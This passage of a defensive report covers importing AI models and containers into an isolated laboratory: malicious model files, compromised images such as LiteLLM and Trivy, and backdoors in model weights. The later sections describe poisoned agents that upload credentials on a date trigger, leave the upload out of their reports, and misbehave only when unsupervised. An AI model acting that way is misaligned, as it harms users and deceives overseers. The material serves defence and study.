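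A digest recorded early in November would have exposed the changed template but not the trojan, which was already in the file.

Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000. That rate is reassuring about this technique, but it doesn't cover all malicious models on the site, because Düzgün's tool looks for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files, and the fake Privacy Filter relied on a script. An importer's risk also depends on which models it chooses, because attackers imitate the ones people are looking for.

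Staff can detect added bytes with simple arithmetic. A GGUF header gives the position of every tensor, so:

surplus = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last tensor, counted from that start)

The surplus should be zero, apart from a little padding. A safetensors reader makes this comparison itself and rejects a file with surplus bytes. The trojan was only 11.47 MB, about 0.03% of a 40 GB model, so file size alone won't reveal it. Düzgün also warns that antivirus programs do not recognise the compressed copy of the trojan that Mir2k put in one of the models.

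### Bugs in the program that reads the file

A file that contains nothing but data can still take over a program that reads it incorrectly. The usual cause is a mistake about size. The header gives the dimensions of each tensor, and the reader multiplies them to decide how much memory to reserve. Computers normally store such numbers in 64 bits. A result that is too large wraps around to a small number, much as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero:

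2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴, which a 64-bit number stores as 0

The reader then reserves too little memory and copies the attacker's data past the end of it, overwriting whatever the program keeps there. A skilled attacker can sometimes use this to run code.

llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF models, had several bugs of this kind in 2026. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), a crafted file could make the program calculate a size of 4 MB when the true figure was in exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) records another, which the fix for a similar bug in the same source file had missed. Two months later, Openwall's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in llama.cpp GGUF Format Parsers* (2026) listed more, the worst of them critical.

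Even with these bugs, GGUF is less dangerous than pickle, which runs functions by design. A GGUF attack works only until someone fixes the bug, but on an isolated network the fix may arrive months late. A site that imports a new model every few weeks and updates its inference server once a year gives an attacker plenty of time to exploit a published bug. The scanners on the staging machine also have to read these files and can have bugs of their own.

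### Scanners and restricted loaders

A site that cannot avoid pickle has three main kinds of defence.

The oldest way to detect malicious code in a model file is to check the file against a list of forbidden operations. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, reads a pickle file without running it and flags it if it contains a function on the list. Such a list is never complete, and it also flags harmless files. For example, ordinary image-recognition models use a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, and attackers can use the same function.

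A restricted loader allows only what is on a list. PyTorch, the main software library for building AI models, has a "weights-only" mode that permits a short, fixed set of functions and stops at anything else. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library. It takes about 14 seconds to analyse the library's source code and find which functions a genuine model would need, then blocks the rest during loading. If a model refers to a forbidden function, PickleBall inserts a dummy and raises an alarm only when something tries to use it.

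Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, can accept a function in an image-recognition model and reject the same function in malware because it checks how the function is used. It steps through the pickle instructions, simulates the risky ones instead of running them, and records what each function would have received and done. It then discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies them as looking like either a model being rebuilt or an attack.

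The two research groups tested these tools on different collections. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, and Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless ones, many of them from the earlier collection.

| Tool | Design | Malicious files missed | Harmless files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tests by Kellas and colleagues* | | | |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 10.7% | 6.3% |
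| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for forbidden actions | 47.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch weights-only | Fixed permitted list | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 0% | 20.2% |
| *Tests by Qin and colleagues* | | | |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted lists | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Very short permitted list | 1.2% | 99.5% |
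| DITTO | Context | 0% | 0.7% |

The second set of figures covers only the files that each tool scanned. ModelScan failed to scan about a fifth of the files, while DITTO scanned them all.

A score of 0% missed is less conclusive than it looks. Suppose that a tool really misses 3.2% of malicious files. Its chance of catching all 92 in a test is:

0.968⁹² ≈ 5%

The test therefore cannot rule out a miss rate of about 3%, even if future attacks resemble past ones. New attacks may differ, because attackers can try their files against a public scanner before releasing them. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious files that got past leading scanners, and heise online's *Hugging Face* describes malicious models that security software could not analyse correctly.

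DITTO's results also depend on which language model judges the files. With its default, an open-weight DeepSeek model, DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious files. When Qin and colleagues substituted a small OpenAI model, it missed 24, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack. With a Google model, it classified every file correctly. An attacker could also hide text in a file to make the model classify it as safe. DITTO resisted this in one preliminary test, which is limited evidence.

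Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine the functions a restricted loader permits into something harmful, although they know of no case. Cherny reports a memory bug in one such loader, PyTorch's weights-only mode, so that mode also needs regular updates.

The right choice depends on how many files an organisation handles. A hosting site that scans a million harmless files would get about 287,000 false alarms at PickleScan's rate and 7,000 at DITTO's. A laboratory that imports a few models a year can tolerate having one in three harmless pickles rejected, since it can usually ask for the model in another format. PyTorch's weights-only mode is a good default for the laboratory, and DITTO's report can help staff understand why the loader rejected a file.

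False alarms also affect how people respond to warnings. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, and all were harmless. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. In the recurring patterns of code around these models, they saw no attempt to verify where a model came from or to make it safe. Some developers may have had good reason to think a warning was false, but a laboratory should not leave that judgement to whoever is loading the model. The import procedure should specify who reviews an alarm and what evidence can clear it.

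### Converting a pickle file before transfer

Meta publishes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as safetensors, so the laboratory's main model needs no conversion. Suppose, however, that the contractor sends an adapter for it as a pickle file. The laboratory can convert the adapter on a *disposable machine*, a computer or virtual machine that holds nothing of value and that staff erase afterwards:

1. Check the pickle file's digest and the contractor's signature.
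2. Copy the file to the disposable machine, which has no network connection, passwords or other models.
3. Load the file with an up-to-date version of PyTorch in weights-only mode. If PyTorch refuses, ask the contractor for a safetensors copy before trying anything less strict.
4. Write only the tensors to a new safetensors file.
5. Open the new file on a clean machine, and compare the names and shapes of the tensors with those that the adapter should have.
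6. Record the new digest, sign the file with the laboratory's own key, and erase the disposable machine.

The configuration, tokenizer and chat template should come from Meta's release. If the contractor had to change one of them, someone should read the changes line by line.

| Danger in the contractor's delivery | After conversion |
|---|---|
| Pickle instructions that run code | Removed |
| Extra bytes outside the tensors | Removed, because the converter writes only tensors |
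| Scripts and spare pickle files | Removed, if staff leave them behind |
| Malicious template or configuration | Remains unless staff replace it |
| Malware stored in the weights' own digits | Remains, but does nothing unless another program extracts it |
| Bugs in the isolated inference server | Remain |
| Backdoor that the model learned in training | Remains |

Step 3 matters most. If staff give up on weights-only mode and load the pickle without restrictions, any malicious code in it will run on the disposable machine. That machine has no passwords or network access, but the code could change the weights before the converter writes them. The laboratory would then sign a valid safetensors file that contains altered weights.

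One way to catch this is to extract the tensors a second time with a tool that does not run the pickle instructions, then check that the two sets are identical.

A volunteer's GGUF file needs different treatment because it contains no pickle instructions to remove. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, rebuilds such a file without hidden data and leaves the weights unchanged. The laboratory would still rely on the volunteer's weights unless it compressed Meta's files itself.

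## Tampered and vulnerable container images

Converting a model file to safetensors removes almost all the executable code in it. No similar conversion exists for a container image, because its purpose is to run programs. The image that serves the laboratory's 70-billion-parameter model holds most of a Linux system, the GPU libraries, Python, the inference server and perhaps a few hundred smaller packages. Staff have to check whether this is the code the publisher meant to release and whether it has flaws an attacker could exploit.

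### How a developer builds an image

A developer writes a *build file*, a short list of instructions, and a build program carries them out in order:

1. It fetches a *base image*, usually a small Linux system such as Debian.
2. It runs commands on top of the base, for example to install Python and the inference server. Most of these commands download packages from the internet.
3. After each instruction that changes files, it saves the changes as a new *layer*.
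4. It writes a configuration file containing the *start command*, which is the program that the container runs first, along with the user account and settings for that program.

When a server starts a container, it stacks the image's layers and presents them to the program as a single disk. If a later layer deletes a file, the program no longer sees it, but the file remains in the earlier layer. A password that a developer copied in by mistake and later deleted may therefore still be in the image, so a reviewer has to check every layer, not only the final result.

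An attacker can add code to a container image by poisoning the base image, replacing a package that the build downloads, editing the build file, or using a stolen password to upload a tampered image. Two builds from the same build file can also differ, because the download sites may offer newer packages by the time of the second build.

Copying an image or unpacking its layers does not normally run the code inside, so an image is easier to inspect than a pickle file. Staff can list, hash and scan the contents on the staging machine without starting a container.

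### Why scanners mostly find honest mistakes

A *vulnerable* image contains a flaw that its developers left in by accident, and it does no harm until somebody exploits the flaw. A *malicious* image contains instructions that somebody added on purpose, and they usually run as soon as the container starts. An image can be both, but the usual scanner is built to find vulnerable ones. It works in three steps:

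1. It reads the package lists that installers leave in the layers, and collects each package's name and version.
2. It looks up each package in a vulnerability database, which records the range of versions that every known flaw affects.
3. It reports the matches, with a severity rating and the version that contains the fix.

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes users' requests to whichever language models an organisation runs or rents. The company behind it, also called LiteLLM, lists a flaw in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, in the code that checks users' keys, that could let an attacker inject commands into the gateway's database. A scanner flags version 1.83.0 and passes version 1.83.7 by comparing version numbers, without examining the code.

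A newly published malicious version has no entry in the vulnerability database, so the scanner passes it. According to Docker, a scanner would have found nothing to flag in the malicious Trivy images of March 2026 because the attackers had not exploited a flaw in Trivy's code.

Databases list malicious releases once somebody has discovered them. For example, an entry for two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March 2026. A scanner whose database is newer than the discovery can therefore recognise an old malicious image.

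Vulnerable and malicious images also require different responses. Staff can often keep a vulnerable image in service for a while by limiting who can reach it. If a malicious image has run, they should treat the machine as compromised and replace every password and key the image could have read.

### The xz-utils backdoor in base images

In late March 2024, a backdoor was discovered in xz-utils, compression tools found in most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent two years earning trust within the project before adding it. Debian, Fedora and openSUSE distributed the malicious packages. On those systems, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads the library that contained the backdoor.

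More than a year later, *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, reported that 12 Debian images on the public registry Docker Hub still contained it. Binarly then looked for images that others had built on those 12, which brought the total to more than 35. Eight of them were versions of an image for OpenCV, a computer-vision library, and four of the derived images were the newest available in their repositories.

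The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories, and Binarly checked only a list it had compiled by hand. It did not check Fedora or openSUSE images, or images built on the derived ones.

Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images, but they declined because the images were already outdated (TechRadar, *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*). Binarly partly agreed, since an attacker needs the backdoor's private key and a network route to a container running an SSH server. Inference containers seldom run one, and an outsider has no route across an air gap, so this backdoor would have posed little direct danger to the laboratory.

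A compromised base image can spread unnoticed into the images built on it. Users cannot readily tell which Debian image an OpenCV image was built on, and Docker Hub has no way to list every image built on a given base. But a derived image normally includes the base's layers unchanged, with the same digests. If the laboratory keeps the layer digests of every image in its isolated registry, staff can search them as soon as someone publishes a list of bad ones.

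All the named Debian tags belonged to development releases, such as "testing" and "unstable", which receive new packages first. A laboratory that accepts only images built on stable releases would have avoided this case.

### From a scanner to an AI library

The attack on Trivy affected more than the images on Docker Hub. Aqua Security (2026), Trivy's maker, traces it to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated builds. On 19 March they published a malicious version, 0.69.4. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), they also replaced 76 of the 77 version tags of a component that runs Trivy inside other projects' builds, and all seven tags of Trivy's installer.

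Two more malicious Trivy images, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, followed on 22 March. Jeremy (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list that neither had a matching release in Trivy's source repository. An importer can check for a matching release in a minute, and doing so would have exposed both images.

Docker warns that some common set-ups effectively give Trivy's container full control of the machine by giving it access to the *Docker socket*, the channel through which programs control Docker. A laboratory with such a set-up could have lost control of its staging machine by scanning a harmless image. Trivy doesn't need the socket to scan an image saved as an ordinary file.

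LiteLLM was among the projects that ran Trivy automatically. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) describes how its build system installed the newest version of Trivy without pinning the version or checking a digest. Attackers obtained a publishing token and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the official container image was not affected because its build file pinned the version of every package.

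The security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

### A signed image from the wrong source

LiteLLM then tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes: a private repository for releases, signed images, version tags that nobody could move, and an approving account tied to one laptop in the office. Attackers got through in October all the same. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's final account:

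1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for AI agents. Colleagues noticed and removed the file, but nobody revoked the key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter that system. There the attacker found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the whole organisation, and used it to collect the tokens of two engineers.
3. The attacker tried to redirect the release system to a malicious copy of the source code but could not get the change approved. The owner's token made it possible to switch off the protections and push the change through.
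4. One stolen token started the release and another approved it. The office laptop would normally have been needed, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to speed up bug fixes.
5. On 21 October, the company's own release system built, signed and published version 1.107.0 with the malware inside.

Early reports differ on the first step because LiteLLM at first suspected a recently patched flaw.

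The signature on this image was valid, but the build record gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm", the real project. A program that compared the record with the expected name, as SLSA requires of consumers, would have caught the extra hyphen and rejected the image. The official source code for 1.107.0 was clean, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (박, 2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, so a laboratory that built the version from that source would have had a clean program.

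The malware was in files that Python processes whenever it starts, even if the application never loads LiteLLM. Starting the container with a different command to inspect it would therefore have triggered the malware as soon as any Python program ran. The malware sent passwords and keys to a lookalike web address. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours later. An isolated server could not have sent anything to that address, but a connected staging machine could have.

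The security company Wiz cites a count of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version from PyPI. The count includes automated copies, so it is not the number of infected machines.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the attack. An isolated site that still holds the old public key will keep accepting the malicious image as genuine. If the site deletes the old key, its older, harmless LiteLLM images will also fail the signature check. The site can instead add the malicious image's digest to a blocklist, which rejects that image and leaves the older ones usable.

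### Waiting before import

Most of these images were available only briefly before someone noticed:

| Malicious images | Time until removal or discovery |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | About two and a half hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About four hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | Less than 26 hours |
| Debian images with the xz-utils backdoor | More than two weeks |

A laboratory that waited seven days after a release before importing it would have avoided all but the Debian images. Waiting disrupts an isolated site less than most organisations, since its imports are already slow. After the wait, staff need to check that the publisher has not withdrawn the version and that the digest still matches the one they first recorded.

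The drawback is that fixes for known flaws are delayed too. The laboratory could allow exceptions for urgent fixes, as long as someone other than the requester approves them. These exceptions should be rare, because an attacker could exploit them by making a malicious release look like an urgent fix.

### What a hostile image can reach on a GPU server

A container provides weaker isolation than a separate computer. All containers on a server share the host's *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which limits the files, programs and devices each container can see. A *container escape* is an attack that bypasses those limits to gain access to the host.

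GPU servers have an extra point of contact between the container and the host. A container cannot use a GPU by default, so most sites with NVIDIA hardware install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit on the host. Each time a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs set-up programs with full administrator (*root*) rights to connect the GPU and its driver to the container.

In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in this step, CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. One of the set-up programs inherited settings from the image. A hostile image could use such a setting to make the program load code from the image, which then ran on the host as root. Wiz demonstrated the attack with a three-line build file.

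On the laboratory's server, that code could read or change everything on the machine, including:

- the weights of every model stored there
- the questions and documents that users send to other containers
- the credentials that the server uses to fetch images from the isolated registry.

The attack works without a network connection. It takes effect before the container's program starts, so running that program as an ordinary user instead of root would not have prevented it.

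NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, an add-on that installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Sites that could not update could turn off the vulnerable set-up program. On an isolated network, getting the fix to the host is the difficult part. The toolkit is not part of any inference image, so importing a newer image does not update it, and scanning the image does not reveal an old copy on the server. The laboratory needs a separate list of host software, including the driver and the toolkit, and should scan and update that software too.

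If the laboratory has to run an image it trusts less, it can run the container inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, or on a server that holds no other models.

### How a clean image becomes a vulnerable one

On 30 March 2026, LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 as a clean replacement after the first attack. It also fixed the flaws that an outside audit and independent researchers had reported. An image of this version would have been about the best an importer could get that day.

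The first new problem became public 16 days later, on 15 April, when a security company described a flaw in a component that connects AI models to tools. Anyone with a valid LiteLLM key could use the flaw to run commands on the gateway. The flaw in the key-checking code followed, and LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.7. A third flaw, fixed in version 1.84.0, could let an attacker reach the gateway's management functions without logging in, under three specific conditions. Someone who imported version 1.83.0 on its release day and did not update it therefore had three known flaws in LiteLLM's own code, not counting any in the Linux system or the libraries underneath.

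More flaws followed in September. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) described a way past the login for the tool connections and a flaw that let a logged-in user run code as root. Researchers at Wiz found them with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding agent. If AI makes flaws easier to find, images will probably go out of date sooner. LiteLLM's developers also worry that attackers with AI agents can work out how to exploit a flaw as soon as the fix is public, so they plan to give organisations the most serious fixes privately before publishing them. A site that imports updates once a month will often still be running the old version well after the fix is published.

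One gateway is too small a sample for estimating a general rate. Researchers also gave LiteLLM unusual attention in 2026, so its flaws may have been found faster than those of a project that gets less scrutiny.

Scanning inside the air gap requires a current vulnerability database, and staff have to carry that in as well. Suppose that a courier crosses every 30 days, and that a flaw becomes public at a random point between two crossings. If the laboratory scans only on the isolated side, the database entry arrives with the next delivery. Staff then see the match and order the fix, which arrives one delivery later:

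average: 15 + 30 = 45 days; worst case: about 60 days

If staff keep a bill of materials for each imported image on the connected side and scan it there every day, the fix can travel with the very next delivery:

average: 15 days; worst case: about 30 days

The second method is much faster, but it leaves a list of the isolated network's software on a connected computer, where an intruder could use it to plan an attack. A site that considers the list too sensitive can shorten the delay by carrying in the database more often than the images, since the database is a small fraction of the images' size. In either case, the scan report should state the database's date, because a result of "no known flaws" from a six-month-old database is very weak evidence that the image has no known flaws today.

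The Debian images show the same effect for malicious code. A scan in mid-March 2024 would have passed them, but a scan of the same files with an April database would have flagged them. Staff should therefore rescan everything in the isolated registry whenever a new database arrives.

Many of the flaws a scanner lists may not be dangerous on an isolated network, because an attacker first needs a way to reach them. Staff can start with the components that handle users' requests or open imported files. A flaw in the program that reads model files is more urgent than one in an unused image-editing tool, because an attacker can exploit it with a file imported through the normal process.

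Scanners that match versions also miss unsafe settings. Wiz examined roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, and nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. A fully updated gateway with a default key would pass the scan and still let in anyone on the isolated network.

### Hardening an image and the server that runs it

A *minimal image* leaves out everything the main program does not need, often including the command line and the tools for installing software. This gives the scanner fewer packages to match and an intruder fewer tools to use. The gain for inference is limited because the server still needs several gigabytes of GPU libraries and Python, which was all the October malware needed.

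*Rebuilding from source* on the connected side avoids using the publisher's finished image. Docker does this for the images it sells as "hardened", and reports that its version of Trivy was unaffected because it had built that version itself and stopped automatic updates when the attack became known. Rebuilding protects against someone who has stolen a publisher's password, but gives less protection against an attacker who is a trusted contributor, like Jia Tan. The build has to use fixed package versions, or it may download a poisoned package from PyPI and put it into an image that the laboratory then signs as its own.

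Pinning by digest keeps servers running the image that staff examined. In October, a site that had pinned version 1.106.2 would not have picked up 1.107.0 through the "latest" tag. Pinning also preserves old flaws until someone changes the digest, so each pinned image needs a review date.

*Admission checks* can enforce these decisions when a container starts. The gate that Mikhalev built for an air-gapped cluster checks digests, signatures and licences. For container images, a laboratory could add rules that:

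- the build record lists exactly the expected source repository
- the last scan used a database less than, say, 35 days old
- the container does not ask for root rights, the Docker socket or access to the host's files.

The 35-day limit would allow a monthly courier to arrive a few days late. With a shorter limit, the gate would block good images whenever the courier was late.

The remaining measures limit the damage if an image is malicious or someone exploits a flaw in it. The inference server can usually run under an ordinary account, with its own files and the model weights set to read-only. An intruder who exploited a flaw like the one in Shriki's report would then not automatically have root rights inside the container, and could not alter the weights from there.

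Administrators can also block all outgoing connections from the container except the few it needs. An air gap prevents connections to the internet, but without this rule a hostile container could still contact other machines on the isolated network, such as the registry or a file server. An inference server that keeps its weights on a local drive mostly needs to answer requests, so a strict rule should cause few problems. Any unexpected attempt to connect is then a useful warning. Staff can check for such attempts by running a new image for a few days on a separate machine with no access to real data.

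## Backdoors stored in model weights

The last of the laboratory's five questions is whether the model has learned harmful behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. This can happen even if the inference image is clean and the weight file contains no executable code. Such a backdoor needs no script or template. It consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model, so a safe file format preserves it.

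### A second policy behind a trigger

A language model turns an input into an output. The output may be text for a person or, when the model works as an agent, a *tool call*, which asks other software to run a command or open a file. A backdoor adds a condition. If C is a clean model and B is its backdoored version, then for any input x:

B(x) = the attacker's target behaviour, if x contains the trigger

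B(x) = C(x), if it does not

The input includes everything the model receives, such as the operator's instructions, the date and any file that an agent opens. Real models only approximate this definition. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measure how close a model comes with two rates:

attack success rate = share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour

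false triggering rate = share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway

An attacker wants the backdoor to activate on nearly 100% of inputs that contain the trigger and on almost none that don't. The model must also perform well enough on ordinary tasks for people to adopt it.

Several other faults can look similar from outside:

| Fault | Where it comes from | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
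| Ordinary error | Gaps in what the model learned | Mostly on hard or unusual inputs |
| Bias | A skew in the training data or in people's ratings | Across whole groups of inputs, so averages reveal it |
| Jailbreak | A user who finds wording that makes an unaltered model break its rules | When someone uses that wording |
| Malware | Instructions that the computer itself carries out | When a program opens or runs the file |
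| Backdoor | An attacker who influenced the weights | When the trigger is present |

Microsoft describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, unlike malicious code, which the computer executes. A backdoored model can do harm only through a person who trusts its answer or a program that carries out its tool calls.

Backdoors can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a US intelligence research programme that built 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors. False alarms were a major problem, because a badly trained model, like a backdoored one, can consistently get one kind of input wrong. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model picks up by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker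 can exploit these without having planted them. A test may therefore show that some condition triggers harmful behaviour without showing that anybody intended it.

### Poisoned data and edited weights

An attacker who cannot access a model can still poison its training data. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs become more like the training examples. If some examples pair a trigger with a target behaviour, the model can learn that pairing along with everything else, and the developer running the training may never notice.

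Much of the training data comes from the public web. Reese and colleagues describe datasets spread across many web domains. When one of these domains expires, anyone can buy it and change what later downloads contain. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection.

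An attacker who has the finished weights can change them directly or train the model further, then pass on the result. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with a built-in memory that looks up stored values. All the changes were in the part that feeds those values into the model's calculations. The altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one standard test and 64.0% in another when the trigger was present, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% when it was absent.

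As before, the publisher's digest can expose edited weights but not poisoned training data.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

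One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the training text

This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

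Two public demonstrations in 2026 started from finished open-weight models. In July, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, had used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that an attacker could take over. This cost under $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise. In October, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to put a backdoor into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the model, working as a coding agent, handed over a project's credentials when it encountered the trigger.

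A more elaborate backdoor needed far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to add a hidden command to their normal work, and no attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

| Experiment | Target behaviour | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish | 250 worked, 100 did not |
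| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switch to German | 50 to 90 |
| Paxton-Fear, fine-tuning | Insecure code | 10 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Hidden command | At least 750, more often about 1,000 |

"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data, though it does depend on the behaviour, the training settings and what the experimenter counts as success. In one series of experiments, Souly and colleagues raised the number from 20 to 90 just by making each training step smaller. Their largest model had less than a fifth as many parameters as the laboratory's 70-billion-parameter model, so applying the figure of 250 to the laboratory's model is an extrapolation.

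### Triggers that an isolated site supplies

An outsider cannot type into an air-gapped system, so a rare code word is a poor trigger unless an insider enters it or it arrives in an imported file. Zhan and colleagues used a trigger that can arrive in a file. It was a short comment in source code, which an attacker could leave in a public project for an agent to read later.

Other triggers need no help from outside, because the site's own work supplies them.

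A trigger can be an ordinary phrase. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* uses "summarize today's meetings", a request any office worker might make. The model then proposes a command that reads a file of credentials. A common phrase activates the backdoor often, which gives staff more chances to notice it. A backdoor can also activate on more inputs than the attacker planned. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often work, and in some models a single token is enough.

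*A date.* Operators commonly include the date in a model's instructions, and an attacker can choose one that falls after acceptance testing has ended.

A project name or a subject can trigger a backdoor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models that behave normally except when they edit Linux kernel files. The models recognise the project from many small cues, so a reviewer has no single word to search for. AISLE found such triggers harder to train because a model can learn the wrong cue. An attacker would need inside knowledge to use a secret project's name as a trigger, but not to use a subject such as reactor maintenance.

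Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave an 8-billion-parameter agent a backdoor triggered by formal, bureaucratic prose, which a government laboratory produces routinely. They also tested a language, a place and a range of network addresses as triggers. All of them worked nearly 100% of the time, with almost no false triggering. The address range is reserved for private networks, so an address in it would suggest that the agent was running inside an organisation.

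A trigger can be the absence of supervision. Reese and colleagues describe an experimental agent that looked for signs that a person was checking its actions, such as a setting that requires user confirmation, and misbehaved only when it concluded that nobody was.

### SilentCall: a date trigger in an agent

The SilentCall experiment is the most detailed study of a trigger that every site supplies, the current year. Pallakonda and colleagues generated about 9,000 conversations in which an agent does software work by issuing commands, and made two copies of each. In the harmless copy, the agent's instructions gave a year before 2026. In the poisoned copy, they gave the year as 2026, and the agent issued one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on both sets.

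In tests with 1,000 requests of each kind, the agents issued the hidden command at least 99.6% of the time when the year was 2026 and at most 0.6% of the time otherwise. In 95% to 97% of the cases where the trigger worked, they also issued the command the user needed, so the requested work still went ahead.

None of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. The same model without this training, shown the same command and its result, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. The agents learned to omit the upload because the poisoned training examples were copies of harmless ones and kept their original replies, which had no upload to report. Pallakonda and colleagues did not reward the omission. A user who reads only an agent's summary would see no sign of the upload.

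Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original, averaged across 18 benchmarks. The smaller models lost about six points, which might lead a careful buyer to ask questions but would not show that the model had a backdoor.

Pallakonda and colleagues also did 161 training runs with different mixtures of data. Installing the backdoor still took at least about 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, the agent usually began to issue the command without the trigger too. Among the models that acquired the backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many harmless examples as poisoned ones avoided issuing the command for at least 98% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on fewer. An attacker therefore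 has to include enough harmless examples to hide the backdoor as well as enough poisoned ones to install it.

These results cover one family of models, one trigger and one command. That upload would fail on an isolated network, but a different command might not need an outside connection. The date trigger is more worrying for an importer, because a laboratory could test such an agent in December, approve it and see it behave differently in January, with every digest still matching.

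### What further training removes

Many imported models receive further training after someone could have planted a backdoor, as when the laboratory's contractor fine-tunes Llama on maintenance reports. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, raised doubts that such training would remove the backdoor. They built models that behaved normally until the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year, and then wrote insecure code or a hostile sentence. The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, especially in larger models. One kind of training, which provoked bad behaviour to correct it, may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

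Further training weakened backdoors more in later experiments than in earlier ones. Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German in response to a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 corrective examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. These examples countered the specific behaviour the attacker had chosen. General safety training may also counter backdoors that produce openly harmful answers, but a defender would have to guess which behaviour to train against if the attacker had chosen a subtler one.

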